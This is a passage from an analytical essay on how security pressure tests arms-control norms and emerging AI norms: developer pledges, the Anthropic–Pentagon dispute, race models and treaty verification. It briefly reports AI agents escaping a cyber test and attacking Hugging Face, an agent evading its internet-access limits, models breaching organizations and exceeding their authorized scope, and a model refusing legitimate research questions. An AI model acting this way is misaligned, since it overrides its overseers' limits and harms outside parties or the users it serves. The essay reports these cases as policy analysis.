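No government that has used chemical weapons since 1997 has claimed a right to them. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, nobody is attacking the norm's validity, so it should be safe. The rule is still accepted, but it is less clear how much it protects a soldier in a trench near Donetsk. The ban seems to have limited which agents governments choose, pushing them towards chlorine and tear gas, which have lawful uses and are easy to deny. It also appears to keep the number of offenders small. Condemnation has preserved the rule, but the consequences of breaking it have not been severe enough to deter a government already under heavy sanctions.

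### Nuclear test explosions

The restraint on nuclear testing lies between these two cases. Governments conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and the late 1990s, about half of them American. The United States has not tested since September 1992, Russia since the Soviet Union's last test in 1990, or China since 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not taken effect. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023 to match the American position. The main nuclear powers have therefore refrained from testing for about thirty years without being fully bound to do so.

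On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not make clear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile flight tests, which the United States already conducts. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department would carry out any explosive test, said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin ordered his officials to prepare proposals on whether Russia should get ready to test. No American explosive test had followed by February 2026, when a senior State Department official accused China of secretly conducting a small one in June 2020. China denied it, and the head of the organization that monitors the nuclear test-ban treaty said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test.

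The phrase "on an equal basis" describes a bargain like the INF Treaty's. Each of the three powers holds back from testing because the others do. Suspicion about very small explosions, which the monitoring network may miss, could end this arrangement as the 9M729 missile ended the INF Treaty. Self-interest has probably kept it in place so far. The United States has more test data than anyone, and it checks its ageing weapons with computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. China would learn the most if everyone resumed testing.

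### Norms that nobody wanted to break

In all of these records, a norm can look strong either because it stops people or because few people want to do what it forbids. Suppose that nuclear powers fight 50 wars against enemies without nuclear weapons. In 47 of them, no leader sees any use for the bomb. In the other three, a leader wants to use it, and the norm stops two of them. The bomb goes unused in 49 of the 50 wars, or 98%. Without the norm, it would have gone unused in 47, or 94%. The norm accounts for four of the 98 points, although it worked in two of the three wars in which a leader wanted to use the bomb.

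The most informative cases are therefore the few in which someone with influence wanted to break the norm, and they give a mixed picture. Eisenhower and Dulles in 1953, Nixon in 1972 and Churchill in 1944 all considered using a forbidden weapon and gave up the idea, but fear of retaliation, doubts about the weapon's value and other people's disapproval were all present. The other cases still count as evidence, because norms also shape what governments want in the first place. Armies that have destroyed their gas stocks and closed their training schools will not be tempted to use gas in the next war, and the Convention is a large part of the reason.

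Wars for limited aims also cannot show what happens when a state's survival is at stake. The United States could lose in Vietnam and survive, as the Soviet Union could in Afghanistan. In 1996 the World Court left open whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons if its survival were threatened. Israel may have come closest to that situation in October 1973, but accounts of what its leaders considered conflict. On present evidence, the norm against using nuclear weapons has held well when states faced defeat abroad, but it has not been tested by a state facing defeat at home.

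The table below rates five norms when pressure on them was greatest. The ratings are rough judgements, and five cases are too few to separate the effects of six features. Clarity does little to distinguish the norms that held, since the INF Treaty had the most exact line and failed. Organizational readiness does no better, because armed forces have been ready to use nuclear weapons throughout, yet the norm against using them has held. Visibility is more helpful in explaining which norms held. A government can hide a prison or disguise a missile test, but a nuclear attack would be public within minutes, so no official could plan one expecting it to stay secret. The usefulness of the banned weapon or practice also matters, as the five withdrawals from the mine ban suggest.

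| | Torture ban (US, 2002) | INF Treaty (2008–2019) | Mine ban (2025) | Chemical weapons (since 1997) | Nuclear non-use (since 1945) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the line | Medium: "severe" is open to argument | High: a range in kilometres | High | High for nerve agents, lower for tear gas | Very high |
| Visibility of a breach | Low: secret prisons | Low: disguised tests | Medium | Medium: samples prove use, not who did it | Very high |
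| Usefulness of the banned act | High in officials' eyes, disputed since | Moderate: ships and aircraft could do much of the job | High for defending a land border | Low against protected troops, higher against others | Low in the wars fought so far |
| Reciprocity | Not required | Essential | Weak: Russia never joined | Partial | Strong between nuclear powers, absent elsewhere |
| Organizational readiness to break it | Low at first, built within months | High in Russia, low in the United States | Moderate: mines are simple to make and lay | Low in most armies, high in Syria | High |
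| Ease of lawful exit | Possible from the treaty, not from customary law | Easy: six months' notice | Easy in peace, blocked in war | Possible from the treaty, not from customary law | No treaty binds the nuclear powers, so there is none to leave |
| Result | Broken in secret, later restored in law | Broken in secret, then ended | Five lawful exits and one disputed suspension | Repeated breaches, all denied | No use |

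## AI norms and the security pressure they have met so far

The norms against gas and nuclear weapons had years to become established before leaders were seriously tempted to break them. The rules now forming for AI are mostly less than ten years old, and many bind only the company or government that announced them. Four have enough support to be worth rating: people should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, people should exercise judgment over lethal force, developers should test models before release, and developers should publish safety frameworks that specify when they would stop.

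### Four candidate norms

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement but signed nothing. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. In December 2024, Congress declared it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for people to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

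Old routines support this rule, since nuclear orders already pass through officers who must confirm and carry them out. The rule may also have held once under real pressure. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how Soviet designers, afraid that an American strike would kill their leaders before they could respond, considered a fully automatic retaliation system but built one that left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

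The rule on lethal force is looser. A US Defense Department directive of 2012, revised in 2023, requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, and lawyers could argue over "appropriate" as they once did over "severe" in the definition of torture. China said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would fit the definition. The United States voted for United Nations resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 and against one in 2025.

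The rules on testing and safety frameworks come mainly from the frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess their models for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep those risks below thresholds they had set. European Union law has since made testing compulsory for the most capable models. In the United States, federal testing is voluntary, and the National Security Agency runs it under an executive order of June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November. OpenAI calls the suit unfair, but it is a sign that outsiders now treat testing as a duty.

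Since January 2026, California has also required large developers to publish a safety framework. They may rewrite it as long as they publish the new version and their reasons. The law therefore protects publication much better than it protects any promise to stop made in the framework.

| Candidate norm | Law | Routine | Kept when it required a sacrifice? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear use | No treaty, an American policy statement | Strong, and older than modern AI | Possibly once, in the Soviet case | Closest to internalized |
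| Human judgment in lethal force | No treaty, an American directive the department can rewrite | Partial | By one company, which the government then punished | Weak |
| Testing before release | Compulsory in the EU, voluntary at federal level in the US | Strong at the largest developers | Sometimes, through delays | Emerging |
| Frameworks with stopping points | Publication required in California | Publication is normal, stopping is not | Rarely | Weak |

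### What Washington and Beijing say they agreed

After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for serious incidents. The Trump administration prefers to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, and the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. China confirmed the channel but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

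The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader plan on 10 November. He expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The article adds that in September Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

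Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Later in the interview he said only that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports both statements. Requiring a human in "any military decisions" would cover every strike, but a general could satisfy the later wording by approving a campaign in which drones then chose each target.

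The Chinese account is less specific. The state newspaper Global Times (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military decisions. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry reported that Trump called for cooperation on superintelligence, but the ministry described no safety mechanism. So the public evidence for the military agreement is one American official's description, which changed during a single interview. The evidence for the 2024 nuclear statement is firmer because both governments published it.

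On the day he met Xi, Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. That position is compatible with a bilateral understanding with China. But Finnemore and Sikkink's norm cascade requires other governments to join, and an arrangement between two rivals looks more like the INF Treaty. American participants also see it that way. At a conference on 2 November, Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security initiatives, advised caution and said that anyone sharing information with China should know what to expect in return. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted China's remote access to advanced chips.

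### Companies rewrite their pledges

In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google responded with a set of principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It removed the list in February 2025. In the accompanying post, executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. They still promised to respect international law and human rights, so the company replaced its own limits with ones set by governments.

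OpenAI kept its rules, but in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. This resembles a derogation clause, and the conditions are sensible. But no court or committee reviews the decision, and OpenAI itself judges whether a competitor's conduct justifies an adjustment.

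Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised in 2023 to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. It dropped the promise in a new version of its policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). It reasoned that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast AI develops. The company now publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports.

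That reasoning has some force, because one company's pause does not make a rival's model safer. However, a promise to stop matters most when rivals are close, and the company no longer promises to stop in that case. The new version moved a unilateral rule closer to a reciprocal one, but no agreement commits the other companies to reciprocate.

These three pledges gave way to ordinary competition, with no attack or emergency, whereas the American government narrowed the torture ban after an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people. Each company could also change its promise at any time, while the states that left the mine ban had to give their reasons to the other parties and wait six months.

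### The "all lawful uses" demand

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, on the day the company's new policy took effect. They met about two other limits, which Anthropic kept. No public evidence links the two events. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute over those limits.

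American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

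In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

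In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services, in a memo with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The same month, American forces captured the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic came to a head after the company raised concerns about Claude's use in that operation. In the California record's milder account, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a conversation with a software vendor, and Amodei then told the department that the company had no objection to it.

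At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that national security depended on the company. On 26 February Amodei said publicly that the company could not agree "in good conscience".

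On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump posted that he would never let Anthropic "dictate how our great military fights and wins wars", and told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The war with Iran began the next day. The department issued the formal designation in early March under two statutes. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that the two sides were "very close".

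### Opposed rulings

Anthropic sued in California over one statute and in Washington over the other. The California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but the appeals court in Washington refused to do the same in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

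The final rulings came a month apart. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, explains how the second court reached the opposite result without rejecting the first court's reading of the statute in its own case.

| Question | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
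| Does motive matter? | Yes, and nothing showed that Anthropic would sabotage Claude | No, so training Claude to refuse some tasks was enough |
| Why did the government act? | To punish criticism, in breach of the First Amendment | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the lack of advance notice unlawful? | Yes | A harmless error |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

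The Washington majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority cited an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions. According to the California record, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that the Washington statute, too, required malicious intent.

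The majority's reading is hard to limit. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the question of whether a logistics contractor would become a supply chain risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. A court could say that the contractor is not manipulating a product, but the case of a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills is harder to decide.

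Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant one, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not decided by late November.

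The department told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on television that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reprints his remarks, notes that the military had used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

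### Who should decide

The government's case is better than the posts of 27 February suggest. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid a weapon or refuse to pay for it, but the public doesn't elect Anthropic's directors. If every supplier could attach its own conditions, military policy would depend on which company had the best model that year. Anthropic accepted part of this argument, since Amodei said in his February statement that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

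Reliability is the government's other good argument. Soldiers need to know that their software will work, and a model that a company has trained to refuse some tasks may also refuse one it should carry out. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court's majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down unexpectedly in an operation. Michael also testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. If he described the offer correctly, no commander could sensibly have accepted it.

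These arguments justify buying from someone else, which Lin agreed the department was free to do and Amodei had offered to help with. They are much weaker grounds for what Hegseth announced, a ban on military contractors using Claude even in work unrelated to the military. The argument about refusals is also a little weak, because the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the two disputed limits were contract terms that could not make the software stop.

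An "all lawful uses" clause permits whatever government lawyers judge to be lawful. In 2002 they judged waterboarding lawful, so such a clause in an interrogation contract would have allowed it. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon can revise. The government can fairly answer that Congress should fix bad laws and did restrict interrogation by statute, though it did not extend those restrictions to the CIA until 2015.

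OpenAI's agreement with the department, reached as Anthropic's talks failed, suggests how much the wording mattered. The contract language OpenAI published at the time barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy required human control, so the department could loosen the limit by changing its policy. In its firmer principles of July 2026, OpenAI says that its contracts allow no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. It adds that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". If the firmer wording is enforceable, the government accepted from OpenAI much of what it punished Anthropic for demanding.

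Neither side has claimed that machines should kill without human judgment. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) reports the military's statement that people made the final decisions when it used AI in Iran. The dispute was therefore mainly about who may set and enforce the limit. This damages the norm less than an open claim that autonomous killing is fine, but it leaves the norm with fewer defenders, because other suppliers have seen what a refusal can lead to. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. It still went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, which a smaller company that sold mainly to the military could not have done after the same treatment.

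Outsiders also objected. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, as did retired senior officers and 149 former judges. Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, reports that the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported a rehearing. These objections resemble those of the military lawyers who resisted the interrogation programme. But they are only modest evidence for the norm on lethal force, because many of Anthropic's supporters were defending free speech or fair procurement.

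Anthropic's record is also less consistent than its stand suggests. On 8 October it announced rules against using Claude to build targeting software or to arm drones. The evaluation firm Vals AI then found that Anthropic's models were among the most willing to mark military targets in images when asked, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable". A few executives can refuse in a contract negotiation, but building the limit into the product takes training and testing that the company had not finished.

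### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026 the companies also gave up something for safety. In July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that act with little supervision, broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 18 August it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

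Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident of better safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

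Anthropic acted again on 30 November, when Amodei announced that each new model would get six extra weeks of work on its values before the main stage of training (Dima, 2026, *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*). The company also moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards. Amodei said that no incident at the company had prompted the slowdown. He put Anthropic's lead over the big Chinese developers at six to twelve months, so if those rivals do not slow down, a six-week delay would use up between a tenth and a quarter of it. The arrangement runs until January, when the company will review it and may extend it.

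These delays are the best evidence that AI developers will accept a loss for the sake of safety. OpenAI held back a finished product while its competitors kept releasing theirs. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February, but by November it was slowing down more than its written policy required.

But the companies had other reasons to pause. Their agents had broken into other organizations' systems, and they faced lawsuits and investigations if it happened again. The pauses were also short, and each company chose its own terms. OpenAI's written thresholds seem to have restrained it less than the incidents did. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk, the highest in its framework. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. Restricting the model's strongest cyber abilities was a real safeguard, but the Critical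 rating did not prevent the release.

### Whether any AI norm is internalized

The developers have not internalized their promises to stop, because they still weigh each time whether to pause. Anthropic worked out how much of its lead it could give up and set a date to reconsider, and OpenAI's framework allows for adjustment if a competitor behaves badly. Whether they pause therefore depends on who the executives are and how close the competition is at the time.

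Among AI norms, human control of nuclear weapons comes closest to being internalized. No government publicly argues for letting a machine make the decision to use them, and the routines for keeping people in charge are older than modern AI. But the norm comes mostly from nuclear command, and few leaders have ever wanted to give the decision away, so we can learn little from it about rules that forbid something governments and companies want.

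Among the newer rules, testing before release has the best prospects. Even companies racing each other test their models, and none of the leading ones defends releasing a powerful model untested. They disagree about who should do the testing and what result should block a release. A bad result sometimes does block one, as with the shelved Astra model. Stopping points are much weaker, and the limit on lethal force has been weakest when a government wanted no conditions from its suppliers.

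Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all published their reasons when they loosened their pledges. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, giving reasons shows that the companies recognize a norm, but the American lawyers who wrote the torture memos also met that test.

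## How an AI race or crisis would test these norms

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all pointed to their competitors when they loosened their pledges. A government under pressure could make the same argument about national survival, and American officials have already used parts of it. The Washington Times (2025) reports that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of mental work.

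### The race argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A rival will build the most powerful AI first unless we hurry.
2. Its lead would be decisive, because nobody else could catch up.
3. The norm slows us down.
4. So the norm must give way.

Estimates of the American lead over China in AI differ. After meeting Xi in September 2026, Trump put it at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes about seven months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. On the two lower estimates, the United States would lose first place if it paused alone for a year. The risk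 is much smaller if a norm takes only a few weeks, as testing before release usually does.

An agreement between the two leaders might not remove the risk either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, and warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome.

The best reason to think a lead would be decisive is that AI may soon do most AI research. Scher and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could produce systems far beyond human ability within months or a few years, so a small lead could grow quickly. Nobody has yet seen this happen. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945, but the Soviet Union still built its own bomb.

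A stronger objection is that the winner may be unable to control what it builds. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race. They think no developer is on course to control superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. If they are right, coming first would be worth nothing. Many researchers are less pessimistic, but Scher and colleagues report that many put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. A decisive lead would also give the trailing country a reason to attack before the leader finished.

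A promise to stop at a danger threshold could halt AI training, but some norms, such as keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, don't slow it at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier, which is probably true of a single project. But safety failures cause delays too. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 because an agent had escaped its limits.

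The last step follows only if the rival would race whatever we do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the supposed situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. The paper objects that racing makes the rival more likely to race too.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this objection matters. Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 3 points, racing alone at 4, a race between both at 1, and holding back while its rival races at 0. If the rival's choice is fixed, racing always brings one point more. But if the rival holds back 70% of the time when the country does, and only 10% of the time when the country races, restraint is worth 2.1 points on average and racing 1.3. Governments that spy on each other probably react this way, though nobody knows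 how strongly.

The race argument also has no natural end, because under it a country must hurry whether it is behind or ahead. The commission wanted a crash programme so that the United States would reach AGI, while Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was already ahead. By contrast, Walzer's supreme emergency ends, at least in principle, once the danger passes.

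### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

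A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The maximum skill level, *µ*, sets how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of safety levels at which no team could do better by changing only its own.

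Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, and that team A's capability is 1.5 and team B's is 1.2. The outcome depends on what the teams know.

If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each expects to win half the time. Cutting safety by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point, but it would reduce the value of the wins it already expects by the same amount. Neither team gains by cutting safety, so both keep full safety and team A wins without risk.

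If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half that capability. Team A therefore chooses 0.75 and Team B chooses 0.6. A still wins, but with a 25% chance of disaster.

If A and B know both capabilities, A's safety level falls to 0.3, which is exactly its lead over B. A's score is then 1.2, and B could match it only by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain. If A chose 0.4 instead, its score would fall to 1.1, and B could win with a safety level just under 0.1. B would take that risk because it values losing at nothing, so an almost 10% chance of success is better. A therefore accepts a 70% risk of disaster to keep B from winning.

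The averages below come from the model's formulas and cover every pair of capabilities the two teams could have.

| What the teams know | A's safety level in the example | Average risk of disaster, *e* = 1 | Average risk of disaster, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 0.75 | 33% | 19% |
| Both teams' | 0.3 | 42% | 23% |

Knowing a rival's progress raises the risk because a leader who sees a close competitor gives up precautions to stay ahead. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, risk can be lower if teams know everything than if they know only their own capability. More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams, an enmity level of *e* = 1 and no information, the risk in this example rises from zero to 60%.

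This complicates arms control, which depends on rivals knowing more about each other. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder to build, and that agreements could let teams leave the racing equilibrium altogether. A government has less reason to race if it learns that a rival is keeping to a limit, but more if it learns that the rival is only slightly behind.

The model assumes that the race happens once, that nobody can inspect or punish a rival, and that research cannot make a fast project safer. It also assumes that the teams agree on what would be a disaster and know exactly how likely it is, and it gives no weight to people outside the teams. It sets the same enmity between all teams and caps it at 1, which excludes leaders who would prefer a catastrophe to a rival's victory. Its percentages therefore mean little outside the model, but the general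 lesson that close, hostile races are dangerous seems sound.

Later work models the race over time. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers advance in rounds, and those who follow safety procedures pay more and move more slowly. But the risk falls only on the developer who skips them, so the model is a poor guide to a disaster that would harm everyone.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested similar choices on people. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more immediately but built up a risk to the player. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The paper concludes that unsafe choices came from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, rather than from a taste for risk alone. The finding fits the companies' explanations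 for loosening their pledges, though people playing a game may not behave like heads of government.

### A suspected secret training run

Suppose that two rival powers have a treaty banning any training run above 10²⁴ operations (steps of arithmetic), the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. One government's intelligence analysts estimate a 60% chance that the other is training a banned model at a hidden site, based on a missing shipment of chips, unusual electricity use and one informant.

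Countries monitoring an AI treaty would have less evidence than the Americans had about Russia's 9M729. A missile needs flight tests before its makers can rely on it, and other countries can track those tests, even if proving which missile flew takes years. They can detect a training run only through its chips, buildings and power use. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would need about a week for 10²² operations, so 1,600 could reach the treaty limit of 10²⁴ in a week. They estimate that 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,600 would cost about $50 million, a small sum for a major power.

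Larger sites are easier to find, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that inspectors could not rule out even a hidden 100,000-chip site with full confidence. It estimates that on the order of a million chips are unaccounted for.

A finished model is even harder to detect, because its developer can use it without releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that a public release attracts scrutiny, whereas internal use gives outsiders no signal. A new missile is of little use without launchers and crews, but a model that speeds up research can benefit its owner while running on servers that also do permitted work.

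The worried government could respond in four ways, each of which would weaken the norm differently.

**Redefinition.** The government starts a large training run of its own, and its lawyers advise that the model is not a covered system. The government could split the training into several runs, each below the limit, and argue that the treaty caps runs, not models. It could also argue that having an old model invent better training methods counts as using that model, not training one. The draft anticipates some of this by setting a limit ten times lower for further training of existing models and requiring written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for any run above 10²² operations. The OLC's 2002 reading had to satisfy only friendly officials, but here the lawyers would have to persuade the rival's inspectors, so a government with a weak argument would probably not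 declare the run.

**Secret violation.** The government moves its project into a classified programme and limits who may see the intelligence about the rival. This protects the informant, who could be killed, but it also stops sceptical experts from checking the 60% estimate. The engineers hear that the rival is already cheating, as Soviet weapons scientists believed the United States was. If the report was wrong, the rival's spies may soon find a real violation by this government.

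Leaders who claim an emergency say that the country's survival justifies the breach. This is true only if the rival is cheating, its model would bring a decisive lead, and the government's own project would finish first. If the government puts the chances of these at 60%, 30% and 50%, its breach has a 9% chance of preventing the harm and a 40% chance of starting the race it feared.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, an emergency would justify stopping a rival instead of copying it, which would leave the ban intact. Any party with credible evidence of dangerous development may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The other parties promise not to retaliate. But the government that acts judges the evidence itself, and the treaty's council reviews its decision only afterwards. A nuclear power that had lost a data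 centre to an air strike would be unlikely to keep its promise not to retaliate.

The draft's supreme-interests clause lets a party withdraw with 12 months' notice, but the party must first hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips. A government afraid of falling behind would refuse to do that. In Rosendorff and Milner's terms, leaving is so burdensome that cheating looks like the better option.

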